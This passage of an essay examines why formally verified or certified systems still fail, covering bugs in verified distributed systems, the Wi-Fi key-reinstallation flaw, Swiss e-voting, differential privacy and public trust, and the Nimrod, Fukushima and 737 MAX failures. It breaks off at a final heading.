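Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, looked for faults in three verified research prototypes, IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar. In a distributed system, several computers cooperate, for example by keeping copies of the same data in case one crashes. They exchange messages according to a set of rules called a protocol, and protocols are notoriously easy to get wrong. Fonseca and colleagues spent more than eight months reading the code and testing it under difficult conditions, such as lost messages and failing disks.

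The study found 16 bugs, none of them in the protocols. Eleven were in or around the unproved code that connects the verified part to the network and the disk. Verdi, for example, saved a full copy of its data after every 1,000 events but deleted the old copy before the new one was safely on disk, so a crash between the two steps lost the data. Nine of the 11 bugs could make a server crash or stop responding, a serious failure for a system meant to survive crashes.

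One of the 11 faults is hard to classify. Code that Verdi's tools had generated from a verified original ran out of memory when one computer fell more than 500,000 requests behind. The logic was correct, but the proof did not cover how much memory the code needed.

Two bugs were in specifications. In Chapar, a check on a sample application could never fail because the condition it tested was always true at that point. In IronFleet, the specification did not require a server to carry out each request only once. Its code prevented repeats, but Fonseca and colleagues disabled that protection by changing seven lines, and the altered program still passed verification. The developers confirmed the gap but did not consider it a bug, because they understood the promised property differently.

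The other three bugs were in IronFleet's tools, and two of them together caused false reports of success. The package shipped with mismatched files that made the prover crash, and the program managing the process misread the crash report as a successful verification. In that state it would approve any program, even one containing a false assertion. Neither fault was in the prover's logic, which De Millo, Lipton and Perlis's critics had hoped to make trustworthy.

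For comparison, Fonseca and colleagues found 555 serious bugs, including 12 in the protocols, in a year of bug reports for four unverified distributed systems. They warn against comparing the totals, since the unverified systems are large products with many users and features that the verified prototypes lack. Jones (2017), in *Empirical Study on the Correctness of, Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, a reply on a safety mailing list, objects that the useful question is which technique produces the most reliable software for the same resources. This is a good objection, and it also applies to Csmith's results, because nobody gave GCC's developers the same time per line that Leroy's team spent on CompCert.

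### A deadlock, a handshake and a rounding error

In May 1999 NASA let an AI program called Remote Agent control its Deep Space 1 spacecraft. Two years earlier, researchers had used a model checker on part of the design. *Formal Analysis of the Remote Agent Before and After Flight*, by Havelund, Lowry and colleagues, reports that the model checker found five errors in how parallel tasks interacted, and that the developers agreed testing would not have found them. During the flight, Remote Agent stopped in a deadlock, with two tasks each waiting for the other. The deadlock did not endanger the spacecraft, and the fault that caused it was in a part that nobody had verified.

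Garret (2016), who worked on the software, writes in *Formal Verification* that the team had built a verified core that was supposed to prevent deadlocks in any code that ran on top of it. He now thinks the failure refuted the idea of guaranteeing a whole class of programs in this way. That may be too strong, because such a core can prevent deadlocks only among tasks that do all their waiting through it. Someone therefore has to check that each new piece of code meets that condition.

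When a phone joins a protected Wi-Fi network, the two sides exchange a few messages, known as a handshake, to agree on a secret key. In 2005 researchers at Stanford proved that the handshake keeps the key secret and that both sides agree on it. In 2017 Mathy Vanhoef and Frank Piessens, of the University of Leuven, showed that an attacker could make a device reinstall a key it was already using, which weakened the encryption. The theorem was still true, because the attacker never learned the key, but the proof did not cover when a device should install it. Manufacturers had to update an enormous number of devices.

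The third case is ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft developed for the FAA. Its advice came from a table too large for some aircraft computers, so researchers trained 45 small neural networks to approximate the table. In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues proved several properties of these experimental networks. For example, certain networks never output "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching, within stated ranges of distance and speed.

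The proofs treat the networks' arithmetic as exact, but computers round. A computer that keeps four digits and adds 0.4 to 1,000 twice gets 1,000, because it rounds down each time. If it adds the two 0.4s first, it gets 1,000.8 and rounds that to 1,001. A network does thousands of such sums and compares the totals to choose its advice, so rounding could change the choice when two totals are almost equal. The program that Katz and colleagues used to find the proofs also rounded its calculations.

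The errors are tiny, so they do not necessarily mean that these networks would give dangerous advice. But in 2020 Kai Jia and Martin Rinard showed that such errors matter for networks that recognise images, by finding pictures that a network misclassified even though a verification program had reported that this was impossible.

### Where the faults were

| Place | Faults | Why the proof missed them |
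|---|---|---|
| Specification | Repeated requests in IronFleet; a check in Chapar that could not fail; reinstalled Wi-Fi keys | Nobody had correctly stated the property that mattered |
| World model | Oversized numbers in CompCert; the uncleared marker in seL4; rounding in the ACAS Xu networks | The real machine did something the model left out |
| Unproved code | Six wrong translations by CompCert; 11 faults in Verdi and Chapar; Remote Agent's deadlock | The proof did not cover that code |
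| Tools | Three faults in IronFleet's tools | The tools crashed or reported success without a proof |

Apart from CompCert's few crashes, the two systematic searches found 24 faults, 17 of them in unproved code. Such code may not always be the main problem, though. Fonseca and colleagues concentrated on the systems' source code and specifications, and they say they may have missed faults elsewhere in the trusted base. Faults in a world model are also harder to find with random tests, because the tester must first think of what the model leaves out.

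On this record, verified software seems to have far fewer faults of the kind the proof addresses, and most of the remaining faults occur where the proved part meets something else. Fonseca and colleagues suggest this is because a proved property can fail in proved code only if a developer makes a mistake in the code and someone makes a matching mistake in the specification or the tools.

### Brittle evidence

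Murray and van Oorschot argue that proofs are an especially brittle kind of evidence. A proof about a real system may depend on dozens of assumptions, and if one is false, nobody knows how to measure how much assurance the proof still provides. For example, seL4's proof about information leaks assumes that devices cannot interrupt the processor, so programs have to keep checking whether a device needs attention. As stated, the theorem did not apply at all to users who needed interrupts, even those who cared only about keeping programs out of each other's memory. The theorem probably contains a separate one that would apply to them, but nobody had proved it when Murray and van Oorschot wrote.

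Another concern is that people may change a system to make a proof work. In 2018 two cryptographers added a message to the handshake of WireGuard, a program for private network connections, and proved the changed version secure. The extra message slowed the handshake, and nobody had put the changed version into use. The proof left users unsure whether the original was insecure or merely hard to analyse. Such a change could even introduce a vulnerability that the proof does not cover.

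The main reply is that a list of assumptions shows inspectors where to look, which is the reason seL4's developers give for listing theirs. Gerwin Klein, who led the seL4 proof, said in 2009 that it takes 7,500 lines of C "out of the equation". Van Oorschot had himself made a similar point in earlier work with Cormac Herley. Fonseca and colleagues' results support this. They found 16 faults, mostly in a few hundred lines of connecting code, and a set of tests aimed at that code could detect 13 of them.

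Brittleness matters less to an inspector who can read and test the assumptions, but even experts find this hard. Benjamin Pierce, a leading researcher in the field, told Murray and van Oorschot that he needed about a week to understand seL4's main theorem well enough to teach it. A model can also contain assumptions that are hard to spot. One ARM processor model they discuss runs to about 7,000 lines, and a reader would have to study it closely to notice that it doesn't always match real chips.

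Most buyers will not check a proof's assumptions, and Murray and van Oorschot write that few people outside certification laboratories have any incentive to do so. In February 2018 they found more than 8,300 web pages that mentioned seL4 alongside terms such as "unhackable" or "bug free", although the developers' FAQ explained that the proofs did not guarantee this. They suggest that a company may choose a verified product to limit its liability or to show that it followed best practice, whether or not it believes in the proof. Some government departments can buy only products that an official body has approved, and the highest level of the Common Criteria, an international standard for security products, requires a formally verified design. In these cases the proof gains institutional trust without the buyer examining its assumptions.

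## How the public responds to guarantees and certificates

Most people learn of a formal guarantee, if at all, from a sentence in the news, a notice on a form or a badge on a website, alongside whatever else they have heard about the organisation behind it. They will never read the theorem or ask what it assumes. Researchers have tested how people react to such messages, though mostly with hypothetical scenarios.

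### News about a nuclear plant

Slovic (1993), in *Perceived risk, trust, and democracy*, argued that trust is much easier to destroy than to create. His evidence came from an experiment in which people read 45 short statements about a nuclear power plant and rated how much each would raise or lower their trust in its managers. Some statements were good news, such as that the plant kept good records, and others were bad news, such as that it kept poor ones.

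Slovic reported only how many people gave the most extreme ratings. Eiser and White (2006), in *A Psychological Approach to Understanding how Trust is Built and Lost*, reanalysed all the ratings from the 103 participants. On a scale from −7 to +7, bad news averaged −4.73 and good news +3.07. The type of news had a large effect, explaining about 45 per cent of the variation that remained after allowing for general differences between participants.

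The most effective of the 26 pieces of good news was that a local board had the authority to close the plant. Five years without problems ranked 14th. Operating according to regulations ranked 25th, just ahead of giving money to local charities. A certificate amounts to a claim that a product meets the rules, and these participants apparently gave little credit for meeting rules.

Later studies found that the size of the asymmetry depends on what people already think. Poortinga and Pidgeon (2004), in *Trust, the asymmetry principle, and the role of prior beliefs*, surveyed 396 people in Britain about genetically modified food. Bad news had more impact overall and among people with intermediate views, but people with clear views for or against the food interpreted events to fit them. *New Information and Social Trust* (2002) likewise found, in two surveys, that both the type of news and people's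 initial trust mattered.

Eiser and White tested the same idea by telling participants that 12 events had happened either in the nuclear industry or in the pharmaceutical industry, which participants viewed more favourably. Bad news had more effect than good news for the nuclear industry, but less for the pharmaceutical industry.

Real events also suggest that trust is less fragile than Slovic feared. Eiser and two colleagues surveyed the same people about nuclear power shortly before and again after the Chernobyl accident. Opinion moved only modestly against nuclear power, and people's earlier attitudes still predicted their later ones well. In Eurobarometer polls, British trust in those who manage the risks of biotechnology fell between 1996 and 1999 but rose sharply by 2002.

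Eiser and White also compared news about single events with news about general policies, such as careful selection and training of staff. In their second study, which used a scale from −3 to +3, good policies raised trust in nuclear managers by 1.69 points and good events by only 0.83. Bad policies and bad events lowered trust about equally, by 1.68 and 1.55 points. A formal guarantee is more like a policy than an event because it covers many cases at once, so it might build more trust than a report of one successful test. This is a guess, since none of the statements tested mentioned a proof. A fault discovered later would be a specific bad event, the kind of news that damages trust most easily.

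### A guarantee about personal data

Differential privacy is one of the few formal guarantees that organisations have asked large numbers of ordinary people to rely on. Apple, Google and Uber have used it. An organisation adds random noise to the statistics it publishes about a group, which limits what anyone can learn from them about any one member.

Take two databases, D and D′, that differ in only one person's entry. An algorithm A is differentially private if, for every set of possible results S,

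Pr[A(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[A(D′) ∈ S]

Changing one person's data can multiply the probability of any result by at most e^ε. A smaller ε (epsilon) gives a stronger privacy guarantee but requires more noise, which makes the statistics less accurate.

*What Are the Chances?* (Nanayakkara, Smart and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a company that asks employees whether they feel supported by their manager and publishes the number who answer "no", plus noise. The manager knows that everyone except one employee will answer "yes", so the true count is 1 if she answers "no" and 0 if she doesn't take part. Without noise, the manager would know for certain whether she had complained.

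Suppose the company uses Laplace noise, which is a standard choice. The probability of a result then falls by a factor of e^ε for each unit of distance from the true count. One employee can change the count by at most one, so she can change the probability of any published number by at most a factor of e^ε, as the definition requires. This holds for every count of this kind, whatever the manager already knows, so it is a class guarantee.

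If the published number is above 0.5, the manager's best guess is that she complained. He guesses wrongly with probability ½ × e^(−ε/2), which is 39 per cent when epsilon is 0.5.

| Epsilon | Manager thinks she complained, if she stayed out | Manager thinks she complained, if she did | Most that one person can multiply a probability by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 48% | 52% | 1.1 |
| 0.5 | 39% | 61% | 1.6 |
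| 2 | 18% | 82% | 7.4 |
| 4 | 7% | 93% | 55 |

All four rows are differentially private, so an employee who hears only that the company uses differential privacy cannot tell whether complaining would barely change what her manager thinks or nearly reveal that she complained.

She also needs to know whether the company or her own device adds the noise. In the central version, the company collects exact answers and adds noise before publishing. The proof covers the published figures, but a hacker who breaks into the company's files can still read her answer. In the local version, her own device adds noise before sending anything, so the company never has the exact answer. This protects her much better but makes the statistics less accurate.

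### Does explaining the guarantee make people share more?

In *Towards Effective Differential Privacy Communication for Users' Data Sharing Decision and Comprehension*, Xiong, Wang and colleagues (2020) asked people recruited online to imagine installing a health app. In the first of four experiments, they analysed 465 people's answers. Descriptions of differential privacy made participants more willing to share sensitive information, such as their medication or income, but did not increase sharing overall.

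This result applies to people who had understood something about the technique. Participants who saw a description had to answer a question about it, and reread it if they were wrong. They all answered the same question again at the end. Only 59 per cent were right the first time, and 75 per cent the second. Xiong and colleagues excluded everyone who was wrong at the end, but the groups that saw no description had no such test. Part of the difference could therefore arise because the people kept in the description groups were more attentive.

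The descriptions based on definitions also failed to convey that the local version is safer. In the first experiment, participants were slightly less willing to share information under the local version. In a later experiment, Xiong and colleagues explained whether the protection depended on trusting the company. Participants then withheld information less often under the local version (11 per cent) than under the other version (14 per cent).

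Cummings, Kaptchuk and Redmiles (2021), in *I need a better description*, studied how people respond to the descriptions of differential privacy that organisations use. They collected 76 descriptions from companies, the press and academic papers, and wrote or chose six that represented the main themes. One called differential privacy the "gold standard" and "the strongest guarantee of privacy available". Another called it a mathematical technique used by companies like Apple and Uber. The researchers then showed 1,208 people either one of the six descriptions or none, and asked whether they would share their salary or medical records.

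None of the six descriptions had a statistically significant effect on willingness to share. The odds of sharing ranged from 0.94 to 1.48 times those of the group that saw no description. These estimates were too imprecise to rule out a moderate effect. For the description with the highest ratio, the true value could plausibly have been anywhere from 0.96 to 2.29.

The descriptions changed what people expected, and sometimes misled them. People who read that they ran "almost no risk" by joining had 2.6 times the odds of believing that a hacker could not get their data. That belief is correct for the local version but wrong for the central one, and none of the descriptions specified which version the organisation used.

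An earlier survey by Cummings and colleagues helps explain why higher expectations did not lead to more sharing. About 60 per cent of respondents cared whether the organisation's data could reach third parties, 52 per cent cared about hackers, and only 41 per cent cared whether published graphs could reveal their information. The leak through graphs is the only one on the list that the central version prevents. Among people who worried about hackers, the odds of sharing were about three times as high for those told there was no risk of a hack as for those told the risk was high. A similar assurance about graphs made no significant difference.

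Nanayakkara and colleagues tested three explanations of epsilon on 963 people, using the office survey. One group saw the chances from the table in words, and a second saw them with a picture made of icons. A third group saw ten examples of numbers the manager might receive, five for each choice. All three explanations made people more willing to share than a standard description that left out epsilon. The odds of being willing to share roughly doubled with the words or icons and nearly quadrupled with the examples.

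People also understood the examples less well than the other explanations. Compared with participants who saw examples, those who saw the chances in words had 4.7 times the odds of a better score on two questions about the risk, and those who saw icons had 7.6 times the odds. An organisation that chose an explanation only by how much data it brought in would therefore use the one people understood least.

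More encouragingly, each increase of one in epsilon cut the odds of sharing by about 19 per cent, so people did respond to the strength of the guarantee when they had information about it. But organisations often put epsilon only in technical documents, and experts disagree about whether the public needs it. In interviews for *We Need a Standard* (2025), four experts considered epsilon very important for the general public, four somewhat important and two not important.

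Smart, Nanayakkara and colleagues (2024), in *Models Matter*, tested ways of explaining a privacy technique on 698 people. They found that labels styled like those on food packaging, listing who could still get hold of a person's data, were a promising way to set accurate expectations. Explaining how the technique works was not enough to do this, but adding a short explanation to the label increased trust. Smart and colleagues also mention that Google's Chrome browser moved away from showing a lock icon for encrypted connections because some users thought it meant the website itself was safe, although dishonest websites can have encrypted connections too.

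### The 2020 census

The US Census Bureau has a legal duty to keep people's answers confidential. In 2010 it protected them partly by swapping some households between areas, and it kept the details of the swaps secret. Its researchers later tried to reconstruct individual records from the published tables. They reported that an attacker who matched the results with commercial data could have correctly identified about 17 per cent of the population. For 2020 the bureau switched to the central version of differential privacy and published its method and its epsilon.

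Many people who used census data reacted badly. The bureau kept state totals exact but added noise to population counts for smaller areas, and errors in trial versions worried demographers and local officials. The demographers Steven Ruggles and David Van Riper disputed the need for the change, arguing that most of the matches in the bureau's reconstruction could have happened by chance. Alabama sued in March 2021, claiming that the altered figures would distort its electoral districts. A panel of federal judges refused to block the method that June.

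Critics of the Census Bureau's use of differential privacy wanted accurate counts, but the theorem guarantees privacy, so they could object without finding a mistake in it. When two properties conflict, a proof of one can lower trust in the other. The old method had also introduced errors, but nobody outside the bureau could measure them. In 2022, danah boyd and Jayshree Sarathy argued that differential privacy had broken a useful illusion that census figures are exact.

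The bureau responded by raising epsilon from 12.2 in trial data published that April to 19.61 in the final figures for drawing districts. This made the counts more accurate but made the guarantee look weak. Taken literally, an epsilon of 19.61 lets one person's data make some result about 330 million times as likely. Nanayakkara and colleagues point out that such a total covers many separate statistics, so it is not comparable with the single count in the office. The practical risk is also probably far below this worst case. But it is hard to reassure anyone with that number. No theorem determines the right value, so the bureau had to choose how much accuracy to give up for privacy, and that choice, unlike the proof, was open to political dispute.

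This evidence concerns officials and researchers, whose trust matters because they decide how to use the data. It is less clear whether the noise reduced ordinary residents' trust in the census. The count coincided with a pandemic and a political fight over whether to include unauthorised immigrants, so any effect of the noise would be hard to isolate.

### Votes that people can check

Estonia has allowed internet voting in national elections since 2007, and just over half of the votes in its 2023 parliamentary election were cast online. Since 2013 voters have been able to check that their computer did not alter their vote, and they don't need to understand encryption to do it. After they vote, the computer displays a code, which they scan with a phone. The phone fetches the encrypted vote from the server and shows which candidate it is for.

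Only about 4 per cent of online voters have typically checked their votes, but that is enough to detect a large attack if the attacker cannot predict who will check. If malicious software changed 100 votes at random, the chance that none of those voters would check is 0.96 to the power of 100, or about 2 per cent. The checks therefore also protect the other 96 per cent of voters, as long as someone who sees the wrong candidate reports it and officials take the report seriously.

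Mihkel Solvak of the University of Tartu found in 2020 that voters who checked their vote reported more confidence that the system had counted it correctly. Checking may not be the cause, since people choose whether to check, and someone who thinks the system is a fraud may not vote online at all. After the 2023 election, the nationalist party EKRE, whose supporters mostly voted on paper, asked the Supreme Court to annul the online votes, and the court refused. Making a check available to everyone did not convince people who already distrusted the system, much as the work on prior attitudes would predict.

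Swiss law required mathematical proofs that the protocol used for online voting was secure, along with certification, and from 2018 it also required publication of the source code. In February 2019 Swiss Post published the code of a new system made by the Spanish company Scytl and invited the public to attack it.

Within weeks, Sarah Jamie Lewis, Olivier Pereira and Vanessa Teague announced a serious flaw in the part of the system that shuffles encrypted votes so that nobody can link a vote to a voter. Each server that shuffles the votes must produce a proof that it has only changed their order. That proof is convincing only if nobody knows a secret relationship between some of the numbers it uses. The code did not ensure this, so a dishonest operator could have chosen numbers whose relationship they knew, replaced votes, and still produced a proof that passed every check. Other researchers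 found the same flaw independently.

Swiss Post replied, correctly, that an attacker would have needed control of Swiss Post's secured systems, but the proof was supposed to protect voters even against insiders. Swiss Post also admitted that the error was known in 2017 and that Scytl had not fully corrected it. Researchers then found more faults, including one in the version that four cantons already used. Swiss Post withdrew that version before the votes of May 2019, and trials resumed only in 2023, with a revised system.

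Publishing the code revealed these problems before the new system had counted any real votes. The legally required proofs and the certificate had missed them. Trust in the old system fell for good reason. Most Swiss voters could not have found the flaw or understood the explanation, so they depended on a few specialists who had access to the code, had no stake in the product and were free to publish what they found.

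### Seals on websites and labels on AI

People only have to recognise a seal or label, which takes even less effort than checking a vote. A dishonest company can therefore benefit from having one too.

In *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications* (2009), the economist Benjamin Edelman compared websites that carried a privacy seal from TRUSTe, then the best-known issuer, with websites that did not. He judged them by ratings from SiteAdvisor, a service that tested whether sites sent spam or offered harmful downloads. About 5.4 per cent of the sites with the seal were untrustworthy, compared with 2.5 per cent of those without it.

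Edelman's explanation is that less trustworthy sites were more likely to apply for the seal, because they had more to gain from it than well-known shops that customers already trusted. As an invented example, suppose that 100 of 1,000 websites are dishonest, and that a quarter of the dishonest sites and a tenth of the honest ones apply for a seal. If the issuer approves everyone, 25 of the 115 approved sites are dishonest, or 22 per cent, compared with 8 per cent of the rest. If the issuer catches four out of five dishonest applicants, only 5 of the 95 approved sites are dishonest, or 5 per cent, compared with 10 per cent of the rest. With the same applicants, approved sites can therefore be more or less likely to be dishonest than other sites, depending on how carefully the issuer checks.

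TRUSTe had limited reasons to be careful, because the sites it certified paid its fees. In 2014 the US Federal Trade Commission charged it with failing to carry out more than 1,000 promised annual checks. Edelman's comparison is weakened because SiteAdvisor did not measure the same thing as a privacy seal. A site can follow its stated privacy policy and still send a lot of spam. But a customer who sees a badge with the word "trust" on it is unlikely to draw that distinction.

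Experiments on labels for AI have produced mixed results. In *Certification Labels for Trustworthy AI* (2023), Nicolas Scharowski and colleagues surveyed 302 people and found that a label increased their trust in AI systems and their willingness to use them, especially when the stakes were high. In separate interviews with 12 people, they found that a label could ease worries about data protection more readily than worries about the AI's performance. Magdalena Wischnewski and colleagues, in *In Seal We Trust?* (2024), found that seals generally did not affect trust in an AI system, except among people who trusted the institution issuing them. Participants most wanted seals showing that someone had verified the system, but they understood these seals least.

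Both studies measured how people react to a label but could not show whether the reaction was justified. If developers of weak systems have the most to gain from labels, an AI label that increases trust could do the same harm as TRUSTe's seal.

### The missing experiment

No published experiment appears to have tested whether members of the public trust a machine or program more when they are told it was "formally verified" or "proved safe". Cummings and colleagues came closest, with two descriptions that mentioned mathematics and a third that called differential privacy the strongest guarantee available. None of the three significantly increased sharing. But people may react differently to a proof about a car or a medical device, because they can picture the accident it rules out.

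There is limited evidence that people come to trust a guarantee by understanding it. They do respond to clear statements of what could happen to them, and they share less information when the protection is weaker. But an explanation can also persuade people who have misunderstood it. Relying on independent experts worked better in Switzerland, though there it led people to lose trust in a faulty system. None of this evidence shows that the public becomes much more trusting when experts approve a sound proof.

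More evidence supports the idea that trust comes through institutions. Seals for AI worked among people who trusted the issuer, and participants in Slovic's study valued a local board with the power to close the plant far more than compliance with regulations. In Poortinga and Pidgeon's survey, people's conditions for trusting the regulation of genetically modified crops included public consultation and making companies liable for damage. But TRUSTe's customers also relied on an institution, so trust gained this way can be undeserved. A proof could help an institution deserve the public's trust by giving it something definite to check, but the institution would still have to refuse approval when the proof's assumptions fail.

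## Assured systems that failed: Nimrod, Fukushima and the 737 MAX

Institutions have sometimes approved a system on the basis of a false assumption. They did so with the British Nimrod military aircraft lost in 2006, the Fukushima nuclear plant that melted down in 2011, and the Boeing 737 MAX, which crashed in 2018 and again in 2019. None of the three had a mathematical proof of safety. Experts vouched for the Nimrod with a safety case, for Fukushima with a calculated accident rate, and for the 737 MAX with a certificate. Like a proof, each of these assurances depends on premises that someone has to check.

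### An aircraft that everyone assumed was safe

On 2 September 2006, Nimrod XV230, a Royal Air Force reconnaissance aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in the air. It exploded, killing all 14 people on board. Fuel had leaked onto a pipe at about 400 degrees, in a part of the fuselage that the crew could not reach and that had no fire-extinguishing system.

An official review led by the barrister Charles Haddon-Cave examined the Ministry of Defence's existing safety case for the Nimrod and reported in October 2009. Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *The Nimrod Review* reproduces its finding that the manufacturer, BAE Systems, and a ministry project team drew up the safety case, with the defence company QinetiQ as independent adviser. The review called the safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish".

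According to *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (Haddon-Cave, 2017), the Nimrod safety case took four years and cost several hundred thousand pounds. The crews and engineers who operated the aircraft had no part in it, and few of them knew it existed. Officials signed it off during a slide presentation, although 40 per cent of the risks, including the one that destroyed XV230, had not been properly addressed.

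The argument that the Nimrod was safe assumed its own conclusion. Pennington reports in *Normalisation of Deviance* that the people involved assumed the aircraft was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years. That record was evidence, but it came from when the aircraft were younger and had a lighter workload. It also included a history of fuel leaks, which people had come to treat as normal.

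Several groups could have noticed the danger. Mechanics knew about the leaks, and those who wrote the safety case had listed the hazard. UKMAMS OBA's *XV230 Chapter 13*, a copy of one chapter of the review, quotes an earlier report that warned of a conflict between shrinking resources and the growing demands of keeping an old aircraft flying. The review found that managers did not track trends in leaks or analyse past failures of the hot-air ducts. According to Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review*, the review concluded that a careful safety case would have found the fire risks and prevented the loss.

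Trust in the ministry's assurances suffered before the review appeared. In May 2008 a coroner said the fleet had never been airworthy and should stop flying, but the ministry kept it in service. UK Parliament's *Defence Secretary makes Nimrod review statement* (2009) records the government's later response, which included a new military aviation authority.

Haddon-Cave still considers safety cases invaluable, but he wanted the ministry to rename them "risk cases" and have its own staff write them, with a major role for the people who fly and maintain the equipment. A writer trying to show that an aircraft is safe can leave out whatever doesn't fit, but showing that risks are under control requires naming them. He also warned that readers take comfort in the complexity of safety-argument diagrams, some of them yards long. The ministry kept the old name, but *MASSC Issue 3*, the Military Aviation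 Authority's manual on safety cases, includes lessons from the mistakes made with the Nimrod.

Moving safety-case work in-house removes the manufacturer's incentive to approve its own product, but the armed forces also want their aircraft to fly. Someone outside the team still has to challenge the safety case. QinetiQ was supposed to do that for the Nimrod but did not, so appointing an independent adviser is not enough by itself.

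### A wave outside the calculation

On 11 March 2011 an earthquake cut off outside power to the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant. Less than an hour later, a tsunami about 15 metres high flooded the site, which stood about 10 metres above the sea. The water disabled most of the backup generators, and three reactors melted down.

The plant's operator, TEPCO, had designed for a tsunami of about 3 metres and raised the figure to 5.7 metres in 2002. In 2008 its own engineers calculated that a wave of more than 15 metres was possible. Managers asked for further study instead of building defences, and TEPCO gave the regulator the new figure only four days before the disaster. Downer (2013) adds in *Disowning Fukushima* that outside experts had repeatedly tried to draw attention to the danger.

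Before the Fukushima accident, a common estimate was one severe accident per 100,000 years for each operating reactor. Counting Fukushima as one accident, three have occurred in roughly 20,000 reactor-years. If the estimate were right for all those reactors, the chance of three or more accidents in that time would be about one in 900. Under the Reactor Safety Study's estimate of one in 20,000 years, the chance would be 8 per cent, which is low but plausible.

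Three accidents are statistically compatible with a true rate anywhere from one in about 2,300 reactor-years to one in 32,000. The 15 years since Fukushima without another meltdown do not narrow this range much. With 400 reactors running, there would be about a 41 per cent chance of a gap that long even if nothing had improved since the three accidents. The record is good evidence against the estimate of one in 100,000 for older reactors, but it cannot confirm or refute the French manufacturer Areva's claim of one core-damage incident in 1.6 million years for its newer EPR design.

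### Four ways to defend a calculation

Downer asked why officials in most countries kept trusting such calculations. He found four defences in what experts, officials and journalists said about the accident.

Some denied that the assessment had failed, because the tsunami was larger than anything in the plant's design basis and so nobody had claimed that the plant could survive it. The American Nuclear Society even suggested that, given the size of the disaster, people could regard Fukushima as a "success". This defence excuses the builders, who worked to the specification they received. But as Downer replies, assessing the risk includes choosing the right conditions to design for, and whoever set the plant's design basis chose the wrong ones.

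Others accepted the failure but considered it irrelevant elsewhere, arguing that the reactors were old or that Japanese regulation was unusually weak. But the reactors were an American design that regulators in several countries had approved, and the United States had 23 more of them. People had made a similar distinction after the meltdown at Three Mile Island. In 1983, the head of safety at the International Atomic Energy Agency called that kind of meltdown "practically impossible" in the Soviet design that failed at Chernobyl three years later.

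Many people also blamed rule-breaking, and TEPCO had indeed concealed safety breaches for years. Downer answers that people in every large organisation sometimes break rules, so an assessment that assumes perfect obedience leaves out a cause of accidents. Rules also cannot cover every situation, so operators sometimes have to improvise, and investigators may later describe a reasonable guess as an error.

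The last defence was that experts had found the mistake and corrected it. Corrections improve assessments, but fixing one mistake doesn't show that there are no others. The next surprise may not be a tsunami. Downer cites an American report on flooding, whose lead author said that a dam failure upstream of the Oconee plant in South Carolina would almost certainly cause a meltdown, and that such a failure was hundreds of times more likely than the wave that hit Fukushima.

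The case for blaming TEPCO is stronger than Downer allows. The Onagawa plant, which belonged to another company, was closer to the earthquake and faced a wave of similar height. It survived largely because its builders had put it on higher ground. So careful people could have prevented the disaster with the knowledge they had. But the same regulator had approved both plants, so the public could not tell from its approval which operator had been careful.

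Trust fell most in the countries that acted on the Fukushima accident. Germany decided to close its reactors. Japan replaced its regulator, which had belonged to the ministry that promoted nuclear power. By the end of 2024, Japan had restarted only 14 of the 54 reactors it had before the disaster. Elsewhere, institutional trust changed little. Downer reports that the number of reactors planned, proposed or under construction worldwide rose from 547 before the accident to 558 by early 2012. In February 2012, the American regulator licensed two new reactors in Georgia over the objection of its chairman, who wanted a binding commitment to apply the lessons of Fukushima.

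### Judging the engineers instead of the aircraft

Fukushima's nuclear regulator relied on TEPCO to tell it about the tsunami risk. Aircraft regulators depend even more on manufacturers, and Downer (2009) argues in *Watching the Watchmaker* that they have no choice.

Downer's example is a test in which engineers fire dead birds from a cannon into a running engine. The rules require the bird to hit the engine's most vulnerable point, but engineers disagree about where that is and how fast the bird should be going. The FAA chose 200 knots because it thought a faster bird would put less stress on the blades, but a pilots' union doubted this. The dispute concerns a single setting in one engine test, and Downer argues that even with unlimited money, the FAA's staff would lack the hands-on knowledge to settle thousands of such questions.

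The FAA therefore authorises some of the manufacturer's engineers, called designees, to check much of the design on its behalf. They usually have 15 to 20 years' experience, and the manufacturer pays them. The FAA had about three designees for each member of its certification staff in 1980, and 11 by 1992. In 1993, congressional auditors estimated that the agency delegated 90 to 95 per cent of its certification work.

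In Downer's account, the FAA can't judge every design, so it judges which engineers are competent and honest, partly from what their colleagues say about them. Defenders of this arrangement add that manufacturers have their own reasons to avoid crashes. After a series of accidents to the DC-10 in the 1970s and 1980s, airlines cancelled orders, and its maker eventually had to merge with Boeing. Downer finds this argument credible but not conclusive, because a company under pressure to sell a new aircraft may accept more risk, and an engineer is rarely the most impartial judge of a system he helped to build.

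### One sensor and a few seconds

The 737 MAX tested this arrangement after the FAA had delegated even more. From 2009, Boeing chose its own designees under the agency's supervision, and they reported to Boeing managers.

The MAX was a new version of a 1960s design, with larger engines that tended to push the nose up in some conditions. Boeing added software called MCAS, which moved part of the tail to push the nose down when a sensor indicated that the nose was too high. The aircraft had two of these sensors, but MCAS used only one at a time.

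The rules allowed that because of how Boeing rated the hazard. The limit of one failure in a billion flight hours applies only to "catastrophic" failures, and regulators allow a "major" one up to about once in 100,000 hours. Boeing rated unwanted MCAS activation in normal flight as major. If the correct rating was catastrophic, the permitted failure rate was 10,000 times too high, and no later calculation based on that rating would have exposed the mistake.

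The rating depended on Boeing's assumption that pilots would recognise the problem and correct it within a few seconds, as they would with other faults in that part of the tail. Congressional investigators later found that in 2012 a Boeing test pilot had taken more than 10 seconds to respond in a simulator and had called the result catastrophic. When Boeing tested the effect of MCAS pushing the nose down, it also did not simulate the false sensor reading that would cause this, so its pilots did not face the confusing alarms that such a reading would set off.

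In 2016 Boeing extended MCAS to lower speeds and let it move the tail about four times as far. Key FAA engineers told the Transportation Department's inspector general that they had not known about the change. Airline pilots' manuals did not explain MCAS.

On 29 October 2018 a Lion Air MAX crashed off Indonesia, killing 189 people, after a faulty sensor repeatedly triggered MCAS. The FAA then estimated that, without a fix, the fleet could suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime, or roughly one every three years. It ordered airlines to remind pilots how to respond and let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing changed the software. The agency was still relying on pilots to respond correctly, an assumption that had just proved wrong. On 10 March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed in a similar way, killing 157.

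### Three days in March

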